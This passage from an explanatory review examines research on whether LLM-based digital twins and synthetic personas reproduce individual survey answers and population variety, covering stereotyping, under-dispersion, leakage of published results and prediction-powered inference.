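Richer personas didn't improve predictions of a population's average answer either. The twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was significant for 125 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues roughly calculate that asking ten randomly chosen people would estimate the average about as well as using the entire set of twins.

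Peng and colleagues labelled each outcome by topic and format, then estimated how each label related to the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans'. Correlations were higher for personality, social judgement, cognition and people's dealings with technology. They were lower for politics, judgements of whether something was good or bad, and questions where one answer was more socially desirable than the others. In the creativity study, for instance, the twins' ratings of ideas did not correlate significantly with their humans' ratings.

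The result for personality is based on only six outcomes, and some of the personas may have contained the answers. One of the 19 studies gave people a 12-item scale of consumer minimalism, the preference for owning few things. Twin-2K-500 already included a 12-item scale with the same name and source. Predicting how someone will answer a scale they have answered before is easier than predicting their response to something new.

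### The default answer as a prior

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers: too little difference between individuals, stereotyping, uneven accuracy across groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality. They explain the first of these in Bayesian terms. Before the model receives any information about a person, it has a prior, a distribution of likely answers to the question. The persona should shift this distribution towards the answers that the particular person is likely to give. In their view, the persona shifts it in the right direction but not far enough. (They call the underlying model the "base LLM", but GPT-4.1 is a post-trained assistant.)

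Part of their evidence is under-dispersion, meaning that the twins' answers varied less than human answers. This was true of 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was significant for 140 of them after a strict correction for multiple tests. In one extreme case, nearly all the twins reported that their father had only completed high school.

They also measured how far the full-persona answers were from three other sets of answers, as a fraction of the scale:

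| Full-persona answers compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Demographic-persona answers | 0.132 |
| Empty-persona answers | 0.175 |
| The answers of the real person | 0.252 |

A twin's answer was thus closer to the model's default than to the answer of the person it was meant to represent. It was closer still to the answer the model gave from only 14 demographic facts, which Peng and colleagues interpret as a sign of stereotyping. More direct evidence comes from one of the studies, in which conservatives supported regulating fees and surcharges less than liberals did, among both humans and twins, but the twins of liberal participants exaggerated those participants' support. Scimex summarises the problem as a twin answering like an average woman instead of an individual one.

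The distances are weaker evidence than they look. The full persona begins with the demographic persona, so the two should produce similar answers. Human answers also contain noise that no twin could predict. In the Twin-2K-500 retest, people's second answers differed from their first by 0.183 on average, which is more than the distance of 0.175 between the twins and the default, although the retest used different questions. Even a perfect twin might therefore be closer to the default answer than to the person's actual answer on a given day.

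Low variation isn't necessarily a mistake either. If predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, their squared error is smallest when their spread is only 0.2 times that of the answers. The twins' answers often varied more than that. When participants rated how grateful they felt, for example, the twins' spread was between 53% and 75% of the human spread, depending on the condition. The twins may therefore often vary too much to minimise error in predicting individuals, given how weakly their answers correlate with people's. This would explain why the full persona improves correlation but barely affects accuracy, because some of the variation it adds matches real differences between people but much of it doesn't.

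A researcher who uses the twins as a silicon sample needs their answers to vary as much as the population's, or the sample will understate how much people disagree. No simulator with a correlation of 0.2 can match the human spread and also have the smallest possible error for each person.

Whether the model gives the persona too little weight depends on how much information the persona contains. To estimate this, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on the same persona data. Unlike a twin, XGBoost needs some participants' answers to each new question before it can predict everyone else's. The comparison covers the 106 outcomes that had more than 650 participants.

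Even with the full persona data and 650 training participants, XGBoost's average correlation stayed below 0.29. By correlation, the twins did as well as an XGBoost model trained on about 180 participants, though they had seen no answers to the new questions. With demographic data alone, they matched a model trained on about 225. This is the study's most favourable result for the twins. For a researcher who has a new question but can't afford a survey, they provide roughly as much information about who will answer higher or lower as a pilot study with 200 people. By accuracy, however, the twins were only as good as XGBoost trained on about 75 people.

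The same comparison also weakens the claim that the model underuses the persona. If 500 answers contained a lot of information about these outcomes, XGBoost should have found more of it. Peng and colleagues conclude that the data are far from sufficient, and that researchers may need new questions that capture more of how people think. But 650 people is a small sample for learning how hundreds of answers relate to an outcome, so 0.29 is not an upper limit. The re-analysis by Ahn and colleagues addresses this more directly by separating the effects of the question, the person and chance in the same data.

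### Familiar and unfamiliar experiments

The 19 studies also include experiments that could have been described in a model's training data and others that could not. The clearest comparison is between two experiments on default effects, the tendency of people to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. One used organ donation, the subject of a famous 2003 paper on defaults, and the other used a less familiar scenario about enrolling in a green energy plan. The human participants showed a default effect only for green energy, whereas the twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy.

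The twins therefore got both results wrong, in a way that suggests recall of the literature. Peng and colleagues call this leakage, because information about the result has leaked into the training data. Leakage can make a simulator look more accurate than it is when the humans also behave as the literature predicts. It was noticeable here because the humans behaved differently.

A study of misinformation had a similar result. Earlier research found that people share fewer false political headlines, relative to true ones, after being prompted to think about accuracy. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,003 people and entertaining headlines, such as a true one about the theft of a solid gold toilet and a false one about pink bananas. Participants rated how likely they were to share each headline on a six-point scale. Judging the accuracy of other headlines beforehand widened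 the gap between ratings of true and false headlines by 0.61 points among the twins. Among the humans, the gap widened by 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A platform that tested the prompt only on twins would have concluded that it works for entertainment news.

Other errors came from the twins being too well informed or too logical. They gave near-perfect answers to factual questions about fees, and their answers indicated more awareness of how recommendation algorithms work. They also chose the quantitatively sound option more often than humans did. Only the humans showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option makes the similar but better option more popular. These errors occurred even though the persona included the person's own scores on dozens of cognitive questions and the prompt asked the model to allow for human limitations.

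The twins responded more strongly than people in some studies and less strongly in others, so researchers can't correct the simulated effects by dividing them all by the same constant. Writing about a grateful moment raised people's gratitude ratings by 0.81 points and the twins' by 1.33, and writing about a loss of control affected the twins' sense of control three times as much as people's. But in a study designed to test whether twins are too obedient, they responded less than people to instructions such as considering the other side of an argument.

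Experts can't reliably correct for these errors in advance either. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, students and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. Respondents were given the average answer in the control condition and estimated the average in the treatment condition. The actual effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of their predictions in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for twins.

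### Uneven accuracy and shifted opinions

Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues found this by training another XGBoost model to predict a twin's accuracy from the person's demographics, then varying one characteristic at a time. They suggest that some groups may be better represented in the language model's training data.

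The choice of score could also contribute. Accuracy favors predictions near the middle of the scale, so people who tend to give middling answers are easier to predict, even with no information about them. If political moderates give such answers more often, predictions about them would score higher even if the model were no better at simulating them as individuals. Retesting participants would help separate the explanations, since some groups in the interview study also reproduced their own answers less consistently than others.

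Some of the twins' average opinions also differed from those of their humans in a consistent direction. The twins expressed more trust in others' fairness and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare than the people they represented. As simulated job applicants, they put more weight on sustainability and work-life balance and less on a firm's prestige. In the earlier Twin-2K-500 test, about 45% of humans supported more deportations of people staying in the United States illegally, compared with 26% of twins. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that presents the project, describes a "blue-shift", in which richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive outcomes.

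Peng and colleagues call part of this pattern "pro-human" and another part "pro-technology". On technology, for instance, the twins were less opposed to hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. When participants learned whether a human or an AI had come up with an idea, humans marked down the AI's ideas and twins marked down the humans'. The "pro-human" label is rather loose, because it also covers the twins' stronger agreement that people should take care of themselves, which is not a standard progressive position.

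These tilts could come from the training text, post-training or the instructions a company adds to its model. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Whatever the cause, someone using twins to test a policy can't cancel out the error by adding more twins, because they all share it.

### Would a newer model do better?

Peng and colleagues reran the studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. None performed significantly better than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, even though models have improved a great deal since then. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500 was not significantly better either, and Centaur, a model trained on choices from psychology experiments, did worse.

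The most useful change was lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Reducing it from 0.7, the value used for the main results, to 0 raised the average correlation from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752. This makes sense because random variation in a twin's answers is unrelated to the person and can only blur the differences between people. Even at temperature 0, the full persona had no statistically significant advantage in accuracy over the demographic one.

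Peng and colleagues replaced the raw answers in the persona with a summary of about 13,000 characters, roughly a tenth of the length. For example, the answers to the 44 Big Five questions became five scores with percentiles. The summary performed about as well as the full record on every measure, which suggests that GPT-4.1's main problem was not losing track of details in a very long prompt.

Peng and colleagues accept that the technology will improve, but argue that progress requires knowing what to fix. They propose testing, among other things, whether the twins vary as much as people do, whether each is closer to its human than to a demographic persona, and whether their errors all go in the same direction. They also recommend using unfamiliar experiments, so that a model can't rely on the published result.

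Greater capability may help with some of these distortions more than others. Better reasoning could let a model infer more about a person from the same answers. But more factual knowledge doesn't by itself make a model better at predicting who lacks that knowledge, and newer models will have been trained on more of the research literature. The interview study also gives some reason for caution, since after a correction for noise, Claude Opus 5.5 was hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting how people differ.

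These results don't rule out a substantial improvement. The newest model Peng and colleagues compared, Gemini 3 Pro, is about a year old. They also took their human benchmark from the Twin-2K-500 retest, which covered different questions, so the highest possible correlation on the 164 new outcomes is unknown. If people's own answers to some of these questions are unstable, even an excellent model would score poorly on them.

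The data and code are public, so other researchers can test newer models on the same 19 studies. These tests become less reliable over time, because the participants' answers could end up in those models' training data. New questions would avoid this problem, but only the Columbia team can ask the same people, because it keeps their Prolific identities private.

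## Separating the question, the person and chance

In the 19 new studies, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was only 0.197. The twins could have missed stable differences between people, or people's answers could change too much from day to day for anyone to predict them. Ahn and colleagues checked this using data from people who answered the same questions twice. More than half of the variation between people was stable, and the twins predicted less than a tenth of the stable part.

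### Four parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues split a person's deviation from the item mean into three parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is a person's stable tendency to answer higher or lower than others on most questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of their answer to a particular question that this general tendency doesn't explain. Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

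Suppose three residents rate three proposals for their town from 0 to 10. The table shows their settled views, without noise. Each cell shows the sum of the item mean, the person signal and the person-by-item signal, in that order.

| | Sunday library hours | Higher parking fees | New swimming pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| Bo | 6 + 0 − 1 = 5 | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
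| Cy | 6 − 1 + 0 = 5 | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 |

Ada tends to like proposals more than her neighbours do, so her person signal is +1. Someone who knew only this about her would predict a rating of 5 for the parking fees, one point above the item mean. But Ada drives to work and rates them 3. The difference of −2 is her person-by-item signal for that question.

On a good day, Ada might rate the library hours 9 instead of 8. Separating that extra point from her settled view requires repeated answers from many people, which a single survey doesn't provide.

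Multiplying each person's deviation on the first occasion by their deviation on the second, then averaging the products, separates the two. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, it cancels out, leaving the variance of the stable part. The same calculation on answers to different questions, such as Ada's first rating of the library and her second rating of the pool, gives the variance of the person signal, because in this model those two answers share only her general tendency. Subtracting that variance from the stable variance leaves the variance of the person-by-item signal. Ahn and colleagues instead estimated all the parts together with a statistical model from generalizability theory, which psychologists use to study how dependable a measurement is.

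The analysis covered 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart, with every answer converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and noise made up 38.8%. Of the 61.2 points of stable signal, 54.8 came from how each person responded to particular questions (person-by-item signal) and only 6.4 from a general tendency to give high or low answers (person signal).

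"Noise" here includes any change of mind during those four weeks. The stable share also depends on the questions. It was about 75% for ten questions about which policies people supported, but 52% for the 29 questions unrelated to those policies.

### Twins against the item mean

To measure individual fidelity, Ahn and colleagues subtract each question's mean from both the person's answer and the prediction. They then calculate the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations across all person-question pairs. This score, de-meaned R², gives no credit for predicting which questions get high answers from everyone.

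They scored predictions from four sources. The first two are the twins from Twin-2K-500 and the twins from the 19 new studies, of which they could use 18. The third is GPT-3's predictions of four political attitudes for respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES). The fourth is SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. Its predictions come from a model that its developers had fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments, so the test uses the other 40.

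The item-mean baseline predicts that each person will give the average answer of the other participants. Ahn and colleagues split the participants into five groups and calculated each group's predictions from the other four, so nobody's own answer contributed to their prediction.

| Data | Simulator's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Simulator's de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| New studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.44% |
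| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.28% |
| ANES | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.83% |

The definition of accuracy varies between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In all four rows, the item mean was 1.1 to 2.9 points more accurate than the simulator, even though the mean contains no information about the individual.

The personas did give the simulators some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions from the new studies to other participants 10,000 times, de-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The association between a twin and its own human is therefore weak but not due to chance.

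The averages also hide large differences between questions. In the ANES data, GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism. Ideology and party are relatively easy to infer from other political facts about a person.

The comparison with the item mean also explains why Toubia and colleagues were more positive about these people's twins than Peng and colleagues were. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the accuracy test that Toubia and colleagues had used, the twins reached 89.0% of the retest accuracy and the item mean reached 92.6%, so a high score on that test doesn't require any knowledge of the person.

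### Why the mean is hard to beat

Twins that have some knowledge of each person can predict less accurately than a method that has none, because variation in the twins' answers adds error when it doesn't match real differences between people. A short formula gives the size of this error.

Suppose that the twins' average prediction for a question is exactly right. Let k be the spread of their predictions divided by the spread of the human answers, and let r be the correlation between the two. Then

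average squared error ÷ variance of human answers = 1 + k² − 2rk

Predicting the mean for everyone gives an error of 1. Varying the predictions adds k² to the error, and the part of the variation that matches real people subtracts 2rk, so varying them reduces the error only if k is less than 2r. The error is smallest, at 1 − r², when k equals r.

In the new studies, the twins' predictions typically had 63% of the human spread, and their average correlation with human answers was about 0.23 at temperature 0. The table shows the error for this correlation at several spreads.

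| Spread of predictions (k) | Squared error when r = 0.23 |
|---|---|
| 0 (the mean for everyone) | 1.00 |
| 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 0.63 | 1.11 |
| 1 (the human spread) | 1.54 |

The twins' predictions have 0.63 times the spread of human answers, and their error is 11% larger than that of predicting the mean for everyone. They vary too little to reproduce the spread of a population, but too much given how weakly they track each person's answers. Moving them closer to the mean would reduce the error to 0.95 times that of the constant prediction, while giving them the full human spread would increase it to 1.54 times. With their current spread, they would need a correlation above 0.315 to have a lower error than the constant prediction.

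These figures are an illustration, because they combine a median spread with an average correlation, and both vary from question to question. The published accuracy scores also use absolute errors instead of squared ones. The twins' averages missed the human item means by an average of 8.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which adds to the error.

### Is the item mean a fair baseline?

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, decided against baselines of this kind. They call the typical human answer an "oracle reference" and raise the same objection as Park and colleagues, that a researcher can't know it until people have answered the question. They instead compared their simulations of members of LISS, a Dutch survey panel, with a model that had no information about the person.

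This is a good objection to treating the item mean as an alternative product, but not to using it to interpret a score in a validation study, where the human answers already exist. Jia and colleagues use a baseline that instead measures how much the persona adds to the model's default answer.

A researcher also needs very few respondents to estimate an item's mean roughly. If the researcher asks n randomly chosen people and uses their average as the prediction for everyone else, the expected squared error is (1 + 1/n) times the variance of human answers. With ten people the multiplier is 1.10, about the same as the 1.11 in the illustration. A very small pilot survey could therefore let a researcher predict individuals about as well as those twins do, without knowing anything about the individuals.

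De-meaned R² gives no credit for a constant prediction, so it avoids most of this dispute. Its low values in all four datasets are a problem whether or not the simulators are compared with the item mean.

### What the twins miss

A linear formula based on the Twin-2K-500 twins' answers predicts about a third of the variance in the person signal but only a tenth of the variance in the person-by-item signal. The same kind of formula based on the participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins were not given, predicts 88% and 58%. These figures are below 100% because a person's earlier answer also contains noise. Since a single earlier answer still predicts more than half of the person-by-item signal, chance doesn't explain why the twins' answers predict so little of it.

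Participants in the new studies answered each question only once, so there is no direct estimate of how stable their answers were. Ahn and colleagues assumed that 61.2% of the variance was stable, as in Twin-2K-500, and concluded that the twins recovered 9.0% of the person-by-item signal. This figure depends heavily on the assumption. If only 30% of the variance were stable, the same predictions would have recovered about a quarter of the signal.

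The twins did far better on some questions than on others. In one part of Twin-2K-500, participants said how much they supported each of ten policies, then estimated what percentage of the public supported each one. The table compares these questions with the 29 others. Each figure is a percentage of the variance in deviations within its set of questions.

| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by earlier answers | Recovered by twins |
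|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimates of public support | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| Other questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The twins recovered roughly a quarter of the stable person-by-item signal in people's answers about their own policy views. On the 29 other questions, most of which came from experiments on judgement and decision-making, they recovered less than 1%, although people's answers contained almost as much of this signal.

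A plausible explanation is that a persona helps only when its contents are related to the question. Someone's party and ideology predict their view of a policy much better than they predict how that person will judge a doctor whose risky operation happened to succeed. But the same pattern could appear if the persona contained useful clues to both answers and the model used only the political ones.

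### Missing information or unused information?

To find out how much the personas could have revealed, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the survey records the personas were based on. Ridge regression predicts an answer from a weighted sum of many pieces of information, and it penalizes large weights so that the formula doesn't fit chance patterns in the data. For each question, they estimated the weights from some participants' answers and then predicted the deviations of others.

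It reached a de-meaned R² of 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with the twins' 5.28%, and 9.00% in the new studies, compared with 4.44%. The records therefore contained at least two to three times as much information about individuals as the twins' predictions did.

This doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the persona. Like XGBoost in the 19 studies, the regression could learn from other people's answers to the same question, for example whether thrifty people tend to answer it differently. Ahn and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a reference point rather than a like-for-like comparison. Some of the unused information may be impossible to use without data on how the persona relates to the new question.

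Even the regression explained only about a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500. The information needed to explain the rest may be missing from the records, or it may lie in combinations of answers that a weighted sum can't represent. Both causes probably contribute, since the language model used only part of the information the regression found, and the regression left most of the stable variance unexplained.

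The results for personas built from less information also suggest that much of the record had little to do with the new questions. With GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, de-meaned R² in the new studies was 0.10% for an empty persona, 2.19% for demographics and 4.44% for the full record. For the person-by-item signal alone, demographics recovered 3.11 points of the variance in deviations, and the full record recovered 4.31. So 14 demographic questions provided nearly three quarters of the signal the twins recovered about people's responses to particular questions, and hundreds of answers on personality, cognition and economic preferences provided the rest.

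Peng and colleagues reran the studies with four other general-purpose models, and none scored much higher than GPT-4.1. With the full persona and default temperatures, the four models scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.05%.

Kinzinger and Hartmann provide the best evidence that a model can use relevant information. They built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, by giving three open-weight models up to 766 of each person's answers, and tested the twins on 183 other questions. In the best version, which used Qwen 3, correlation across people rose from 0.299 with basic demographics to 0.590 with the full record, which is three times the average in the 19 new studies. The extra answers helped most where the model's default answer was usually wrong, raising accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions and by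 2.2 points on the easiest third.

Across all its versions, Qwen 3 had almost exactly the human spread. With k = 1 and r = 0.59, the error formula gives 0.82, so twins like these could beat the item mean while varying as much as people do. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared their twins only with an empty persona, so it is unknown whether the twins actually beat the item mean.

The results probably differ from those of the 19 studies largely because of the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann randomly divided the questions from a single survey between the persona and the test. Although they removed near-duplicates, a test question about someone's job or home would often have had related questions in the persona. In the 19 studies, the new questions were on topics that the original survey had mostly not covered. Many of Kinzinger and Hartmann's questions also concerned facts, which are easier to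 predict from other facts than attitudes are. Their panel also includes many refugees and other migrants, so its members' circumstances may differ more, which would make them easier to tell apart.

Choosing the right information seems to help less than having a lot of it. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that selecting the questions on which people's answers varied most worked no better than selecting questions at random. Jia and colleagues searched each person's earlier answers for those closest in meaning to the new questions. On the panel's core questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers when given no information about them, 50.7% when given background facts, and 52.1% when also given a summary of their earlier answers. Adding the closest earlier answers raised this to 53.1%. Jia and colleagues also found that accuracy depended more on how much people disagreed about a question than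 on which model answered it.

The evidence therefore suggests that the main limit is how relevant the persona is to the new question. Models can distinguish people reasonably well when the persona contains answers to similar questions, as it also did for the General Social Survey in the interview study. But twins are often meant to answer questions unlike any the person has answered before, and the person-by-item signal is hardest to recover for those questions.

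### What a weak correlation is worth

Even weak twins might be useful alongside a human survey. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* introduces the term "statistical substitutability" for the extent to which twins let a researcher collect fewer human answers without making the conclusions less valid.

The method, called prediction-powered inference, needs twins of everyone in the survey and of a larger group whom nobody has surveyed:

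estimate = w × (average prediction in the larger group) + average of (human answer − w × prediction) in the surveyed group

The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much the twins count toward the estimate. If the twins are always two points too high, the error appears in both terms and cancels, so the estimate can be unbiased even when the twins are biased.

The gain in precision comes from correcting for luck in who takes part. By chance, a survey might include too many people who like a proposal. If their twins also give higher ratings than the twins in the larger group, the formula adjusts the estimate downwards. This only works if the twins can tell who likes the proposal more than others do. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls by

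r² ÷ (1 + number surveyed ÷ number in the larger group)

As the larger group grows, this approaches r², so a correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance by at most about 4%. A survey of 1,000 people with an unlimited supply of such twins would be about as precise as a survey of 1,042 people without them.

Wang and colleagues calculated this limit for 12 comparisons from the classic experiments in Twin-2K-500. They first removed the average effect of each experimental condition so that differences between conditions would not inflate the correlations. The median correlation was 0.028, which gives a limit of less than 0.1%, and the largest was 0.260, which gives a limit of 6.7%.

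Reproducing the average effect didn't make the twins better at predicting individuals. In an experiment on framing, which describes the same choice in terms of gains or losses, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for humans and 0.94 for twins. But the correlation between individual humans and their twins was 0.003, so those twins were no use as a statistical aid. The largest correlation came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

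Wang and colleagues also asked whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. Making up for that missing tenth requires a correlation of at least 0.316, which none of the 12 comparisons reached. In simulations at the studies' actual sample sizes, all 500 attempts failed for every comparison.

They then chose a more favourable test, a survey of 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans that measured how much each side exaggerates the other's hostility. Party membership is directly relevant to these questions, and every persona included it. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest reduction in variance, 6.9%.

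Even the 6.9% relied on a weight calculated from the complete human data, which a researcher trying to collect fewer human answers wouldn't have. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight from 115 people instead, adding any of the six models' predictions made the estimates less precise than using human answers alone. This was a harsh version of the test because it applied corrections learned from the partisan survey to twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants, and differences between the two samples magnify any error in the weight. Giving GPT-5.4's predictions full weight, which requires no estimation, reduced the variance by 4.3%.

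These savings don't account for collecting the personas, which took nearly two and a half hours per person for Twin-2K-500. Twins with a correlation of 0.59, like the best ones in the German panel, could reduce the variance by up to 35%. A long questionnaire might then be worthwhile, especially if a company had already collected the answers for another purpose.

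## Stereotypes and missing variety in simulated populations

The simulated people in a silicon sample for an opinion poll should disagree with one another about as much as real people do, and along similar lines, even if they don't each match a real person. Often, though, members of the same demographic group give answers that are too alike, and different groups give answers that are too far apart.

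Suppose five homeowners and five tenants rate a proposed rent cap from 1 to 7.

| | Homeowners | Tenants | Overall average | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 (average 3) | 2, 3, 3, 6, 6 (average 4) | 3.5 | 2.80 | 0.25 |
| Simulated answers | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 (average 2) | 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 (average 5) | 3.5 | 0.80 | 2.25 |

The variance within groups is people's average squared distance from their own group's average. The variance between groups is the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average. The two add up to 3.05 in both rows, so a researcher who checked only the average and the overall spread would find no difference between the real and simulated people. But owning or renting explains 8% of the variance among the real people and 74% among the simulated ones. Three of the five real homeowners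 like the cap at least as much as the average tenant does, while in the simulation every tenant likes it more than every homeowner.

Losing variety within groups and widening the gap between them are different kinds of error. If a simulator is told only that someone is a tenant, its best prediction is the tenants' average, 4. Predicting 4 for every tenant and 3 for every homeowner would remove all the variety within the groups but keep the correct gap between them. A simulator that makes the best prediction for each person will therefore produce people who are too alike. Moving the averages to 5 for tenants and 2 for homeowners misrepresents the groups and makes the predictions worse.

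### Profiles that pull answers towards the group

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a demographic profile affects a model's answers. They used 1,000 participants from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, answered the questions first with no information about the person, then with a profile that gave the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.

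Zhong and colleagues correlated each person's answers with the model's across the 55 questions, then averaged the correlations over people. Adding the profile raised this score for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. As with other correlations across questions, a model can score well by predicting which questions get high answers from nearly everyone, and the models already scored between 0.34 and 0.60 without a profile. The models that scored lowest without a profile gained the most, and the five that improved all ended up between 0.605 and 0.617.

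Zhong and colleagues then measured how far the model's answers moved towards the centre of the person's group, meaning the median answer to each question among people who share a characteristic such as age. They counted how often the model's answers were closer to this centre than the person's own. The answers of another randomly chosen member of the group would be closer about half the time. Given a profile, GPT-5.1's answers were closer for 81% of people and Qwen2.5-72B's for 83%.

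A model could get a high rate just by giving everyone middling answers, which would be fairly close to the centre of any group. To rule this out, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among people 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If the model's answers were unrelated to people's groups, shuffling would make little difference. For the five models whose scores had improved, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates on all six characteristics. These models were therefore pulling people towards their own groups in particular. The test doesn't show that group membership accounts for the whole pull, since the shuffled rates could also be above 50%.

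Zhong and colleagues call this pattern "alignment by stereotyping". A model that knows six facts about a person can hardly do better than give the typical answer for people like them, so closeness to the group's centre is not a fault in itself. The better evidence of stereotyping is that five of the seven models also placed the groups farther apart than they really are. Six had too little variation within groups. The pull towards the group's centre was stronger in the larger model of each family compared, rising from 28% to 55% between two sizes of Llama and from 69% to 83% between two sizes of Qwen.

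In a further test, Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments that GPT-5 had generated from the same demographic facts. All seven models stayed farther from the group's centre, and the average rate fell from 66% to 44%. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 81% to 32%. They conclude that a dialogue history preserves more of a person's individuality than a list of labels does.

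However, answers that move away from the group don't necessarily move closer to the person. GPT-5.1's correlation with people's real answers fell from 0.613 with a profile to 0.539 with a career conversation and 0.574 with an investment one, both lower than the 0.584 it reached with no information. The details in an invented conversation are not facts about the real person, so the variety they add can match real differences only by chance. Zhong and colleagues also tried 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, and three of the four models they tested again moved away from the group's centre. But they measured only the distance from the group in this comparison, not whether the answers were closer to the person's own views.

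### Personas that determine too much

Six facts describe a person only roughly, but more detailed personas can have the same effect. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 participants from each of 28 countries. The attributes included the participant's country and personal values, which the survey measures with a separate set of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the real person had also answered.

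Suchecki and Florès used the persona to predict the human and the synthetic answers, and compared how much of the variance it explained in each. The table uses the variance of the human answers as its unit. The second and third columns are approximate because they combine two averages from the study.

| | Variance explained by the persona | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
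| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's, but most of the variation came from differences between personas, as in the rent cap example. Real people with the same attributes disagreed with one another far more than synthetic respondents with those attributes did. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because a persona's attributes determine the synthetic answer much more strongly than the same attributes determine a real person's.

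They also estimated the typical human answer for each persona. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with it and GPT-5-mini's 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the real people's own answers. The models' correlations with the answers of the individuals behind the personas were only 0.28 and 0.26, whereas a simulator that always gave the typical answer would have reached 0.44. Some of the shortfall in predicting individuals is unavoidable because a persona leaves out some of what shapes a person's answer, but the models' version of the typical answer was also distorted.

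Part of the distortion comes from which attributes the models relied on. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, but only about a third in people's. The models tended to give the most weight to the attribute closest in meaning to the question. For example, a model might predict that someone who respects tradition opposes adoption by gay couples, when that person has a gay son and supports it.

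When Suchecki and Florès withheld the dominant attribute, the model's answers were no less formulaic, and the second-ranked attribute became dominant on 13 of the 15 questions. They compare the model to a judge who guesses a person's opinion from a few cues and applies the same rule every time.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce the missing disagreement either. The variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the persona left unexplained. Post-training may contribute to this, since it can make a model's output less varied.

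Each synthetic respondent's answers were also too easy to predict from one another. By one measure, describing people's answers to the 15 questions took nearly ten independent patterns, but describing either model's answers took only about five.

### Persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, study this flattening across whole populations. They use the term persona collapse for when simulated people with different personas behave in only a few ways. They created 1,144 personas by combining 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics, hobbies and appearance. Eight models used these personas to complete a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, judge 131 moral scenarios and write short self-introductions. They compared the personality results with those of the 2,058 people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset.

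One can treat a person's 44 answers as coordinates in a space with 44 dimensions, where people who answer similarly are close together. Xiao and colleagues used three measures to compare the simulated population with the real one in this space:

- Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" means no farther away than a set number of their closest human neighbours.
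- Uniformity measures whether the simulated people are spread out or clumped. It compares the distance from random points to the nearest simulated person with the distance from simulated people to each other. The score is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when people form tight clumps with empty space between them.
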